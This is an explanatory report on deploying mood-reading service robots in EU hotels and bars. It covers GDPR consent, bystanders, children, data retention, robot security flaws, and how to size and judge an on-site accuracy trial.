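Canada's privacy commissioners reported in October 2020 on Cadillac Fairview, which had put cameras inside the digital directories of 12 shopping centres. The software estimated visitors' age and gender, not their emotions. The company said it kept no images, but a contractor had stored about five million numerical representations of faces. The commissioners found that the company lacked valid consent, because shoppers looking at a map would not expect it to analyse their faces, and door stickers referring them to a privacy policy were not enough. The company had already switched off the cameras and deleted the data it had no legal need to keep, and the commissioners had no power to fine it.

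The company in this case apparently did not know what its supplier had kept, so an operator that relies on "we delete everything" could be wrong. A hotel can reduce that risk by inspecting the stored data itself.

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case about a mood-reading service robot in 2026 or earlier. The robots are probably too rare to have attracted many complaints, and the EU's duty to tell guests about emotion recognition is only four months old. That duty is the easiest for an inspector to check, since it takes little more than a look at the door and the kiosk, so the first case about a robot may well concern a missing sign.

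## Asking guests for consent and deciding what to keep

In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian data protection authority decided that only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing callers' emotions. A hotel elsewhere in the EU should expect a similar decision about analysing its guests' faces. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in better service, but *Video devices & data protection* (2026), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, tells organisations that use this argument to check first whether a less intrusive method would work. For example, staff can usually find out what guests would like to drink by asking them, which is less intrusive.

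### What counts as a yes

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain these conditions with examples from apps, shops and schools, most of which apply easily to a bar.

Consent is freely given if the guest can refuse without losing anything she would otherwise get. Beats for Love, a music festival in the Czech city of Ostrava, did not give visitors that choice in July 2026. Staff photographed every visitor's face at the entrance, with glasses and scarves removed, and linked the picture to a chip in the visitor's wristband to prevent ticket fraud. Visitors found out only shortly before the festival. Trojánek (2026), in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, an article for a Czech digital rights group, calls this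 forced consent. A hotel would put its guests in a similar position if it first mentioned a compulsory mood-reading robot at check-in, after they had paid for the room and flown in.

Consent is specific if it covers one stated purpose. A guest who agrees to a drink suggestion has not agreed to let the supplier train its software on her face, so the training needs a separate question. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a plain-language summary, rejects "improving user experience" as too vague, and that wording could easily appear in a brochure for a mood-reading robot.

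For consent to be informed, the guest must know at least who is collecting the data, why, what kind of data it is, and that she can withdraw her consent. For it to be unambiguous, she must agree through a deliberate act. Silence, a pre-ticked box or continuing with the order does not count. She must also agree before the processing starts. This is awkward for a robot that uses its camera to notice arrivals, but a pressure mat or an infrared sensor could detect them without taking a picture.

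The EDPB gives the example of a ticket seller that collects consent with one click but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during office hours, which breaks the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Once a guest withdraws, the hotel must stop the processing that relied on her consent and delete the data it collected on that basis, unless it has another lawful purpose for keeping it. It cannot retroactively claim legitimate interest as the basis for that processing.

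Sensitive data, such as a face template used to recognise somebody, usually requires explicit consent, which means the guest expressly states that she agrees. On the telephone, pressing a button or clearly saying yes is enough, so a button labelled "Yes, read my mood" would probably be enough in a bar.

Even with a guest's full consent, a hotel is not entitled to collect data it doesn't need. Some of the rules may change, because the EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026.

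### Four ways to ask

| Method | Free | Specific | Informed | Unambiguous | Easy to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at the door | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| Clause in the booking terms | No | Rarely | Rarely | No | Rarely |
| Spoken question from the robot | Yes | Yes | If the question is complete | If the robot hears correctly | Yes |
| Button pressed before the camera turns on | Yes | Yes | If the text beside it is complete | Yes | Yes |

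A sign can satisfy the duty to tell guests about emotion recognition, but it isn't enough to establish consent. Walking past a sign isn't a deliberate agreement, and a guest who has to cross the lobby to reach her room can't refuse. A good sign still helps, because guests who have read it will understand the robot's question faster.

The EDPB does not accept agreement to general terms and conditions as consent to the use of personal data. Booking terms are also impractical for getting consent, because someone else often makes the booking, such as a company's travel department or one parent in a family, and people who drop into the hotel bar for a drink haven't booked anything.

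Asking for consent aloud is closest to ordinary service, and the GDPR allows spoken consent. However, the hotel has to be able to prove that the guest agreed, and a recording of the answer may also contain nearby guests' conversation. The robot could also mishear the answer. Rossi and colleagues report that, on a set of test sentences, BRILLO's software recognised 83% of order confirmations but only 75% of order rejections. If a robot used the same software to ask for consent, it could miss about one refusal in four. In many of those cases it would only repeat the question, but in some it could mistake the refusal for a yes. A designer should therefore treat everything except a clear yes as a no.

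A button meets the conditions most easily. The robot can log the time of the press and the version of the text on display without recording the guest's face or voice, and the guest can withdraw consent by pressing again. The EDPB also accepts gestures, such as waving at a smart camera, if people know what the gesture means, but the camera has to be on before the guest consents in order to detect the wave. The consent button has to be separate from the one that starts an order, because pressing a shared button could just mean that the guest wants to order. Some guests can't see or reach a button, so it is probably best for the robot to ask aloud and accept either a press or a clear spoken yes.

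### The Robo-Barista's question

At every visit, the Robo-Barista in Edinburgh offered to "detect if you need a stronger coffee" and asked whether the customer wanted to try this. It asked before the analysis and for a single purpose, and customers who declined still got their coffee.

But the question did not mention the face. A customer could reasonably have thought the robot would look at how much coffee she had ordered that week. The question also did not say that the detector used Google's and Microsoft's cloud image services, which normally requires sending them a picture, or how long anyone would keep the picture. Lim and colleagues recorded audio of the conversations but no video. Their sign-up form may have explained more, but they do not publish its wording.

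A better version might be:

> "I can look at your face, guess how tired you are and suggest an extra shot if you seem to need it. The university runs me. I would send one picture to Google and Microsoft, and nobody keeps it afterwards. The guess may be wrong. You can press the green button to try it and again to stop, or tell me how strong you want your coffee."

This takes about half a minute to say, and a card beside the machine can give the details. The university could use the sentence about the picture only if it were true of both companies. A robot that analysed the picture on board could instead say "the picture stays in this machine, and I delete it straight away". The warning that the guess may be wrong goes beyond the EDPB's minimum list, but the EDPB says people sometimes need more information to understand what they are agreeing to, and a guest who expects an accurate reading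 has misunderstood the offer.

The last sentence of the script may lead some people to decide against the detector, because it reminds them that they can ask for a strong coffee themselves. That reminder is a fair way to find out whether they want the detector.

Some people used the Robo-Barista without signing the consent form. A sign sent newcomers to an online form, but they could take a loyalty card from a dispenser beside the robot and start ordering free coffee straight away. Of the 136 conversations in which customers answered the robot's closing questions, 8 were with people who had not completed the form. Lim and colleagues, who describe this as an unexpected pattern of use, set those conversations aside, but the robot had already recorded them. It could have been set to record only once the customer's card number was linked to a signed form. A hotel that relied on a registration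 page would need the same check.

### Friends and bystanders

Moodie's camera can capture up to four people. If four friends walk up to such a kiosk and one presses the button, she can't consent for the other three, and software can crop them out only after the camera has photographed them. It is safer to have one marked seat, a narrow lens and a plain screen behind the seat. The kiosk should also work for however many of the friends want to use it. If it needs all four, a reluctant friend will be under pressure to agree, and her consent won't be free. A label on the display, or lights that turn blue for "sad", would reveal a guest's mood to her friends, so the consent question should mention that.

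Bystanders have no chance to give or refuse consent. The EDPB says that consent can justify video surveillance only in exceptional cases, because everybody in the picture would have to give it. Its guidance gives the example of a hotel that uses face recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed, but the system is unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have agreed too. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data protection law, explains that under this strict view the software processes the biometric data of everyone it compares with the stored faces, including people it can't identify.

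BRILLO recognises registered customers by their faces at both the kiosk and the counter, so a European bar that copied it would need consent from everyone whose face it checked. The Robo-Barista avoided this by recognising its regulars from a code on their loyalty cards, so it didn't have to use face recognition on anyone else.

Microphones are harder to aim than cameras. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) warns that advanced microphones can record background conversations, and that people may behave less spontaneously if they think somebody could be recording them. If customers lower their voices near a robot, the bar is worse off, even if the robot deletes every word. The EDPB also tells companies that control the data not to rely on the wearer of the glasses to inform other people. By the same reasoning, a hotel can't rely on a guest who agrees to be recorded to tell people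 at the next table.

Staff are a separate case because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely. A bartender's signed consent form would therefore do little to justify a camera that covered the work area.

### Children

The GDPR lets children consent for themselves from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 in some countries, but that rule covers online services offered directly to a child. A robot in a lobby probably isn't such a service, since the EDPB describes these services as provided at a distance. The rule therefore gives a hotel no clear age at which a child can agree to have a robot read her face.

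One decision suggests that regulators will be strict about consent. In August 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined a school that had tested face recognition for taking attendance in one class. According to Mondaq, the school relied on consent, which the authority held invalid because of the imbalance of power between the school and its pupils. A hotel has less power over children than a school does, but a seven-year-old would still find it hard to refuse a talking robot.

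The safest policy is not to read children's moods, but the robot would first have to identify which guests are children. Software can estimate age from a face, and Trojánek describes a Czech chain of tobacco shops, Traficon, that began testing this in 2026. The system warns staff when a minor is in the shop and removes advertisements for tobacco and alcohol. It can also choose advertisements by age and sex. Traficon says that it stores no personal data, and Trojánek accepts that the system works by estimation. But the system still has to analyse children's faces to estimate their ages.

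A kiosk that sells alcohol has to check customers' ages anyway, so it can offer the mood button only after that check. A robot in a lobby could ask the guest to confirm that she is an adult, which the EDPB accepts in some low-risk situations. Some children would lie, so the hotel should also limit the harm from a false answer, for example by storing no data.

### Guests who have been drinking

Under the GDPR, a guest has to understand what she is agreeing to, and a guest who has had several drinks may not. The regulation sets no limit on how much a guest can drink before consenting, and the robot can't check how drunk she is before asking, because that would mean analysing her without her consent.

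The robot could instead ask for consent only with the first drink and let the consent lapse when the order is finished. Bartenders should be able to switch the feature off for the evening. A guest who was drunk when she consented should be able to have any record deleted the next morning without having to prove how drunk she was.

### When a guest says no

A guest who refuses mood reading must get a genuinely equivalent service from the same business. The EDPB does not accept the argument that she could go to a competitor, so a hotel can't justify a compulsory mood-reading kiosk by saying that guests can use the bar across the street. She should have the same drinks at the same price and the same place in the queue. If she can only order without the camera by finding a waiter in another room, the service isn't equivalent.

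A guest who withdraws consent may lose the mood-matched suggestion. The EDPB gives the example of a fashion shop that sends personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences. A customer who withdraws consent goes back to receiving ordinary discounts, which the EDPB does not consider a penalty. The hotel could likewise give the guest its standard suggestion, such as the bar's most popular drink.

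Offering discounts for consent is riskier. The GDPR does not rule out every incentive, but the hotel would have to prove that guests consented freely. A very small incentive, such as a free olive, probably wouldn't worry a regulator. But if a €14 cocktail cost €9 for guests who consented, those who refused would pay €5 more per drink, and many people would reasonably see that as a charge for privacy.

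The robot should accept a refusal with a reply such as "No problem, what would you like?" Replying "Are you sure? It's fun!" puts pressure on the guest, particularly in front of friends. The robot should also remember the refusal for the rest of the visit, using a room number or loyalty card if the guest has given one. To remember an anonymous guest's refusal, it would have to recognise her face, which she doesn't want it to analyse, so it should instead wait until she presses the button.

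### How many people would agree

The study closest to a bar setting is *I Know What You Would Like to Drink* (Rossi, Giura and colleagues, 2021), from the team that developed BRILLO. The researchers recruited 78 people online and excluded three for inattention. The remaining 75 watched two videos of an actor ordering from a robotic arm. In the first, the actor registered a name, age, gender and favourite drinks, hobbies and music. In the second, the robot recognised the actor's magnetic card, suggested the same drink as before, played music the actor liked and talked about the actor's hobbies.

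Of the 75 viewers, 57.3% were comfortable giving the robot personal information, 25.3% were uncomfortable and the rest were neither. Given the sample size, the true share of comfortable people could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 68%. The viewers were 26 years old on average and risked nothing, because the actor was the one who registered. The robot also didn't read anybody's mood. People choose whether to tell a robot about a hobby, but it can read their mood from their faces without their help, so the study probably overstates how many guests would accept mood-reading.

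Surveys about emotion recognition itself are rarer and older. In 2015 Andrew McStay, who studies emotion technology at Bangor University, surveyed about 2,000 people in the UK. Around half objected to emotion detection in any form. About three in ten accepted it if nobody could identify them, and fewer than one in ten accepted it if the data was linked to them. Attitudes may have changed, but the large gap between the last two groups is a reason for robots not to keep guests' names.

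Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, gives newer figures on recording in general. In the representative survey it reports, 43% of people aged 16 and over had used smart glasses or would like to, but 76% did not want other people's glasses to record them, and 82% thought it important that the glasses clearly show when they are recording. Evidently many people like the glasses but dislike being recorded by them. Guests in a bar could likewise enjoy using the mood kiosk but resent sitting near it.

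A full explanation of how a robot handles guests' data may improve their experience rather than scare them away. *Be More Transparent and Users Will Like You* describes a 2018 experiment by Jonathan Vitale and colleagues that compared a humanoid robot with a touchscreen kiosk. Both asked people to let the system store their faces for later recognition, and people reported a better experience when the system was open about how it handled their data. The experiment did not involve emotion recognition or a bar, so a hotel would still need to test its own wording on guests. The EDPB suggests a similar test, in which a panel of customers read the text and then describe what they understood.

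Survey answers are a rough guide to whether guests want emotion recognition. A hotel with a proper opt-in button can count how many guests press it, and if only 5% do, the feature isn't worth much to its guests.

### Discard the reading or build a profile

A robot needs data on a guest's expression only until it has chosen a response. Face classifiers are small enough to run inside the robot, so it can take a picture, label the expression, suggest a drink and delete both the picture and the label within a minute. If the guest later asks what mood data the hotel holds about her, the hotel can tell her it has none.

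The alternative is to keep a profile of each registered customer, as BRILLO does. Its long-term memory holds customers' personal data, the drinks they ordered, the topics they liked talking about, the length of their conversations, whether they ordered at the kiosk or the bar, and an average estimate of how engaged each customer was with the robot. Rossi and colleagues do not report how long the robot keeps any of this.

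A profile lets BRILLO avoid suggesting a smoothie that the customer disliked last time. But the designers could delete the engagement average without changing any of the robot's drink suggestions. The average may help the robot decide how much to talk to a returning customer, though it already estimates engagement afresh during each conversation.

These periods would be reasonable for a hotel in the EU. Only the last follows from a fixed number in the law.

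| Data | Purpose | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Picture or sound | Computing a label | Seconds |
| Mood label | Choosing a response | Until the guest has the drink |
| Order and rating | Suggestions for a registered guest | While she keeps the account |
| Record that she agreed | Proof of consent | While somebody could still bring a claim |
| Technical log | AI Act, from December 2027 | At least six months |

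A technical log that contains the emotion label, the time and the room number could reveal a guest's mood despite other privacy protections. A supplier should design the log to record the software version, faults and confidence scores, and leave out anything that could identify a guest.

Hotels sometimes keep mood data for as long as their security footage, which is a mistake. The EDPB considers a few days enough for most security footage, and datenrecht.ch notes that storage beyond 72 hours needs a stronger justification. Hotels need those days because staff may not discover damage until the next morning, but a mood reading used to recommend a drink isn't needed after the guest has been served. The EDPB also warns against using security footage for unexpected purposes such as marketing, so a hotel shouldn't run mood software on cameras it installed against theft.

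### What a mood history could reveal

A year of mood labels, stored with dates, drinks and room numbers, might suggest a bereavement, a failing marriage or depression, even though a single "sad" label reveals little. The records might show that a guest orders doubles on the evenings when the robot labels her sad, or that it labels her cheerful only on trips without her husband.

The history could also be wrong and look convincing. Suppose a contented guest has a mouth that naturally turns down, and the software labels her sad on 80% of her visits. After 20 visits, her profile has about 16 "sad" labels. Anyone reading it would be more confident that she is often sad than they were after the first visit, even though the same error produced all 16 labels.

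The hotel's marketing department would most obviously want a record of a guest's mood and drinking, since sad people seem willing to pay more. An employer who paid for the room might want to know how an employee was coping. A life insurer could be interested in the drinking, and a lawyer in a custody dispute in both the drinking and the mood. A hotel that has deleted these records can't hand them over. There is no well-known case of anybody obtaining mood data from a hotel robot, but courts already order companies to hand over other kinds of customer records.

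A robot can also reveal part of a guest's profile in conversation. BRILLO's developers warned that personalisation in a public place could breach confidentiality. For example, a robot that asks a woman "Another double whisky?" in front of her manager reveals what she has ordered before.

### When outsiders get in

Deleting data protects guests from a later theft but not from somebody who takes control of the camera while it is running. In October 2019 the Japanese travel company H.I.S. apologised for a flaw in the Tapia robots that stood by the beds in about 100 rooms at one of its Henn na hotels, near Tokyo. The security researcher Lance Vick had found that a guest could hold a contactless chip to the back of the robot and use it to load an unapproved program. After checking out, that guest could have watched and listened to the next people to sleep in the room. Vick had reported the flaw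 to the company about three months before the apology. H.I.S. said it had found no sign that anybody had exploited it.

More recent flaws affected whole fleets. In August 2025 a researcher who uses the name BobDaHacker described a weakness in the system that controls Pudu's restaurant robots. The system checked that users had a valid login but not whether they were allowed to control a particular robot, so a stranger could have sent another restaurant's robot to the wrong table. Pudu fixed the problem after the researcher contacted some of its large customers.

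In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in humanoid and four-legged robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots received their Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth and protected that connection with the same built-in key on every machine. An attacker who knew the key could insert commands where the network name should go, and the robot would run them with full control of the system. An infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range, such as those in the same hotel lobby. The same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent data about itself to outside servers every five minutes without telling its owner.

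In February 2026 *The Verge* reported that a man trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller had gained access to thousands of other people's vacuums, including their cameras. The vacuum is a household product, but it had the same weakness as Pudu's system, which gave one customer's login access to another customer's machine.

Storing guests' data exposes it to theft for longer than analysing a live camera feed does. Attackers entered the reservation system of the Starwood hotels in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and discovered the intrusion only in 2018. The UK's data protection regulator, which fined Marriott £18.4 million in 2020, estimated that the breach affected about 339 million guest records worldwide. If the database had held mood profiles, the attackers could have reached ones recorded years earlier.

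An operator can reduce the risk of live spying by choosing a robot with a shutter that covers the lens until a guest presses a button, and a switch that cuts power to the microphone. Someone who broke into the software could still misuse the camera and microphone while a guest was ordering, but couldn't watch the bar all night waiting for a guest to sit down.

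## Testing the robot in its own venue

Even if its camera has a shutter and it stores no data, a robot is worth having only if it recognises the emotions of the venue's own guests well enough to serve them better. Published accuracy figures can't show whether it does, since almost none come from working venues. An operator can find out with a trial, but it has to be larger than most pilots, mainly because few guests are sad at any one time.

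### How many flags are right

Suppose 200 guests order from a bar's robot and 10 of them are sad. The base rate, or share of guests who are sad, is then 5%. The face software has a sensitivity of 60%, so it flags 6 of the 10 sad guests. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 171 of the other 190 guests unflagged and flags 19 by mistake. The robot therefore flags 25 guests as sad, and 6 of them, or 24%, actually are.

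A bar manager who read "60% sensitive and 90% specific" in a brochure probably wouldn't realise that three flags in four are wrong. Most of the flags are for guests who aren't sad, because there are far more of them, so improving specificity helps much more than improving sensitivity. If the software flagged all 10 sad guests with 90% specificity, only 10 of its 29 flags (34%) would be right. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, it would flag 6 sad guests and about 2 others, and be right about three times in four.

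The share of correct flags also changes from venue to venue. If an airline put up 200 stranded passengers in the hotel and 40 of them were sad, the original software would flag 24 sad guests and 16 others, so 60% of its flags would be correct. The same is true of medical tests. *Study design* gives an example of a test that detects 32 of 40 ill people in a group of 200 and also flags 40 healthy people, so 44% of its positive results are correct. If only 10 of the 200 had been ill, the figure would have been about 14%. A hotel therefore can't rely on the share of correct flags that a supplier measured somewhere else.

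### Adding the voice

Suppose the robot also analyses guests' voices, with 50% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and the voice software's mistakes are independent of the face software's. Of the guests whom the face software flagged, the voice software will also flag 3 of the 6 who are sad and about 4 of the 19 who are not (19 × 0.2 = 3.8). When both programs flag a guest, the probability that she is sad is 3 ÷ 6.8, or about 44%.

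| Rule for flagging a guest | Guests flagged | Sad guests among them | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anyone | 0 | 0 | None to count | 95.0% |
| Face | 25 | 6 | 24% | 88.5% |
| Face, with 99% specificity | 8 | 6 | 76% | 97.1% |
| Both face and voice | 7 | 3 | 44% | 94.6% |
| Either face or voice | 61 | 8 | 13% | 72.4% |

Requiring both signals nearly doubles the share of correct flags, but the robot then misses 7 of the 10 sad guests.

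The 44% also depends on the two programs making independent mistakes. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls this a strong assumption in medicine, and in a bar it is probably false. A tired guest has a slack face and a slow, quiet voice, so both programs may label her sad for the same reason. If the voice software flagged half of the 19 wrongly flagged guests instead of a fifth, both programs would flag 12.5 guests and be right about 3. That is 24%, the same as without the microphone.

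The little evidence from robots is mixed. In *Self context-aware emotion perception on human-robot interaction* (2024), combining face and voice worked no better than using one of them. The face and voice programs both mostly mistook other emotions for neutral, but often in different samples. *Exploring Emotion Expression Recognition in Older Adults Interacting with a Virtual Coach* (2023) reports that software on average recognised facial expressions better when people were not speaking, which is when a robot has no voice to analyse. A trial should log the face and voice readings separately and count how often both are wrong about the same guest.

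### Whose answer counts

To count right and wrong flags, the operator has to know which guests were sad. The best available evidence is a brief, private answer from each guest who has agreed to take part. Labels from staff, or from people watching a video, would mostly show whether a guest looked sad.

An observer's label for someone's emotion can differ a great deal from that person's own. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, outside annotators' emotion labels agreed only weakly with the participants' own, with an average score of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Participants sometimes answered that no label on the list fitted, which the annotators never did. The list on a hotel's screen should therefore include "tired", "calm" and "none of these".

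El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how well models trained on observers' labels matched speakers' own reports of their emotions. On spontaneous monologues the models scored about 0.3 for valence and close to 0 for arousal, where 1 is an exact match. Valence scores were much higher, up to about 0.8, when a language model rated the topic as personally significant to the speaker. Ordering a drink presumably isn't personally significant, so the higher scores may not apply to a robot in a bar.

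How people are asked to rate their feelings also matters. Speakers who rated themselves straight after a monologue agreed with observers at 0.30 for valence and about 0 for arousal. In another collection, actors who rated themselves while watching recordings of their scenes agreed with observers at 0.78 and 0.56. Acting probably explains part of the gap, but people watching themselves on video are also observing their own faces. A supplier that asks guests to rate their feelings from a replay may therefore get a more flattering result than one that asks them at the bar.

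After the robot takes its reading, but before it offers anything, a screen only the guest can see should ask how she feels. She can tap a word or a point on a grid of valence and arousal, as the people who talked to the Sanbot robot did. The robot must not reveal its label before she answers, because a guest who has just heard that she looks sad may answer differently. The trial can store the label and the answer under a random number, without her name or room.

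Self-reports also have weaknesses. *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty recall, the wording of the question and differences in power between the people involved. Sad guests may also be more likely to refuse to take part, which would make the base rate of sadness look lower than it is.

### Alternatives the robot should beat

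A program that never labels anyone sad would be correct for 95% of the 200 guests, while the robot with the face software is correct for 88.5%. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for a rare state. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (2024), a review, nevertheless found that accuracy was among the most widely used measures and that only a minority of studies reported others such as sensitivity and specificity. The robot scores higher than the program on macro-F1, at 0.64 against 0.49. Sensitivity, specificity and the share of flags that are correct are more useful to a bar, because they show how many sad guests the robot misses and how often it bothers the others.

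If the robot outputs several moods, the test should compare it with a program that always gives the venue's most common answer, which may not be "neutral". Before talking to the Sanbot robot, 9 of the 20 participants said they were calm, 7 attentive and only 3 neutral. Cardia Neto and colleagues found that their automatic labels for photographs were neutral more often than those given by 22 human participants, and they doubt that people perceive complete neutrality at all.

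The bartender is a second alternative, and one the bar already pays for. During the trial, the bartender can write down a guess at how each consenting guest feels, without seeing the robot's label or the guest's answer. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a service robot. The weak agreement in the customer service study suggests that bartenders won't be very accurate either, but they may know, for example, that a guest has just come from a wake in the function room.

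Asking guests how they feel can't do worse than emotion recognition if their own answers are the standard. For a fair comparison, the robot could ask some guests aloud how their evening is going, and the operator could compare their spoken answers with the ones they tap in privately. If 3 of 10 sad guests said so aloud and no other guests claimed to be sad, asking would have a sensitivity of only 30%, but everyone it flagged would be sad. To test drink choices, the robot could ask guests what they are in the mood for, and the bar could compare their ratings of those drinks with ratings of drinks matched to detected moods.

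### How many guests a trial needs

*Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, a study from Mozambique, uses a standard sample-size formula that also applies to testing how well a robot recognises sad guests. The number of sad guests needed is Z² × S × (1 − S) ÷ W², where S is the expected sensitivity (the share of sad guests the robot identifies), W is the margin of error and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, the trial needs 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² = 92.2, so 93 sad guests. If 5% of guests are sad, it needs 93 ÷ 0.05 = 1,860 guests in all.

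Some people will drop out, and *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) includes an allowance for this among its planning steps. The Robo-Barista study kept only 21 of its 53 recruits to the end. The robot requested a short form after every third coffee, but Lim and colleagues received only 12 forms, from 8 people. Asking for a single tap should lose fewer guests, but a trial that lost them at the same rate would have to recruit about 4,700.

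A pilot with 200 guests would include about 10 sad ones. If the robot flagged 6 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. At the same rate of sadness, a pilot with 50 guests has an 8% chance of including no sad guests. Pilots of this size can show that the camera fails in dim light or that guests hate the question, but they are too small to support a supplier's claim that the robot detects sadness.

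An operator needs fewer guests to estimate the other figures. The operator could estimate a 24% share of correct flags to within 10 points from 71 flags, which would take about 570 guests. Estimating a specificity of 90% to within 2 points takes about 910 guests. That precision is worthwhile because a few points of specificity make a large difference to the number of false flags.

Bujang recommends very large studies only when there is already good evidence that a test is highly accurate, and advises against one that would merely establish a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. By that standard, 1,860 guests is too many for a detector that the operator expects to miss four sad guests in ten. The operator would do better to test 570 guests first and stop if most of the flags are wrong.

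### Differences between groups

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed a rebuilt version of the face software from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. The software sorted test images into four emotions with 68.19% accuracy, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, but its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was only 45.61%. The researchers accepted this partly because older people were not the installation's main audience. Older guests are a large part of the audience in many hotel lobbies, and the researchers said that other uses would have to resolve the problem before certification.

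They also found that an earlier version was about 54% accurate but had an average confidence of only 27%, barely above the 25% that four equally likely labels would give, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. A hotel can ask a supplier for confidence scores and results by group before it agrees to a trial.

An on-site trial should compare the robot's results by at least age, sex, skin tone and first language, as guests choose to describe themselves. One hotel can't realistically measure sensitivity for each group. If a fifth of its guests were over 70, it would need about 9,300 guests to include 93 sad ones over 70. False flags are much easier to compare, because most guests in every group aren't sad. If the robot wrongly flags 20% of the guests who aren't sad in one group and 10% in another, a trial with about 200 of these guests from each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

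### Whether the offers help

With the invented gains and losses from the earlier table of responses, asking a question after all 25 flags would bring a gain of 6 × 2 = 12 from the 6 correct flags and a loss of 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 from the 19 false ones. That is a small net gain, and only if every sad guest welcomed the question. Suggesting a stronger drink would bring a gain of 6 and a loss of 19 × 9 = 171. For that suggestion, 90% of flags need to be correct, and even the software with 99% specificity is right about only 76% of the time.

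A robot that reads emotions accurately could still make offers that nobody wants, so the operator has to test the offers as well. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, programmed a delivery robot to stop too far from each of 40 people and then apologise. One apology was fixed. For the other, a Google model described the person's emotion from a video clip and adapted the apology to it. Thirty-one people preferred the adapted apology, but the model's descriptions matched their own reports of their emotions hardly better than they matched the reports of the 9 who preferred the fixed one. The published examples of adapted apologies are also longer and warmer, so people may just have liked a better apology. People trusted the robot no more with the adapted apology than with the fixed one.

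A comparison with randomly chosen offers would separate the effect of reading a guest's mood from the effect of the offer's wording. Whenever the software flags a guest as sad, a computer could randomly give her either the offer designed for sad guests or one drawn at random from the same list. Neither she nor the staff should know which she got. Guests who aren't flagged can be left out, since the robot would treat them the same way in either case.

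This test needs even more guests. The Robo-Barista's satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 2.33 on a ten-point scale, and a hotel's might be similar. If the right offer raises a sad guest's rating by two points and does nothing for anybody else, the average gain among flagged guests is about half a point, because only 24% of them are sad. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the trial needs about 370 flagged guests for each kind of offer, which means nearly 6,000 guests in total.

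The operator should record satisfaction, spending, complaints and alcohol served for each kind of offer. If spending and alcohol rise but satisfaction doesn't, the robot is making money from guests' moods without benefiting them. Guests' behaviour is worth recording alongside their ratings. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 27 people to an experimental group and 15 to a control group, then offered them a drink on the way out to test whether the robot's persuasion affected their behaviour. A bar can get similar information from its till records.

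Ordinary faults can distort the results. The Robo-Barista's coffee machine rinsed itself at unpredictable moments and then reported that it was out of service, and the installation needed a support team of four. Hong and colleagues measured a 6.82-second delay for each reading from the cloud. The operator should log these faults and delays, or guests' irritation with a slow machine will look like dissatisfaction with its mood readings.

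### Signs of failure and when to switch off

Complaints are too rare for a trial to compare their rates well. Distinguishing a 2% complaint rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 guests for each kind of offer, so the bar has to keep counting complaints after the trial ends.

Repeatedly misreading the same guest is one sign of failure. If the software wrongly flagged contented guests 10% of the time by chance, it would flag the same one on five visits in a row only once in 100,000. It is therefore worth checking why a customer gets the same suggestion every time, like the Robo-Barista's extra shot. A robot that keeps no history can't detect this, so staff should ask regulars about it. Several complaints from guests of the same age group or nationality are another sign, even if the total number is low.

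Published guidance covers this stage only in general terms. Hernandez and colleagues propose 12 guidelines, which include reporting results by demographic group, giving users a way to send anonymous feedback and detecting when new data differ from what the software can handle. IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), from the engineers' professional association, gives guidance on deploying and decommissioning systems that imitate empathy, and is free to read. There seem to be no published thresholds for switching off a robot's emotion recognition. These are suggestions for a bar with about 200 guests an evening:

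| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot suggests alcohol to a guest whom staff have stopped serving | Switch mood reading off at once |
| The software flags fewer than 16 or more than 34 guests on two evenings in a row | Switch it off, check the camera and lighting, and test again |
| The supplier updates the software | Keep it off until the 570-guest test has a good result |
| The robot wrongly flags one group twice as often as another | Switch it off for everyone until the supplier fixes it |
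| Mood-based offers do no better than random ones by the planned end of the trial | Remove the feature |

With an average of 25, chance would normally produce counts between 16 and 34. Chance alone would push the count outside that range on about one evening in 20, so the rule requires two evenings in a row. A change in the crowd, such as a funeral party, could also push the count outside that range, so the bartender's opinion is useful. The rule about groups applies to everyone because a robot that switched mood reading off for one group would first have to sort guests by age or race. To check that rule after the trial, the bar would have to repeat the private question periodically, perhaps for a week every few months.

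The operator should write down the thresholds before the trial starts, when nobody has a result to defend, and someone other than the supplier should decide whether the robot has crossed them. The bartender must be able to switch off emotion recognition while the robot keeps serving drinks, or staff would have to choose between a faulty feature and a closed bar.
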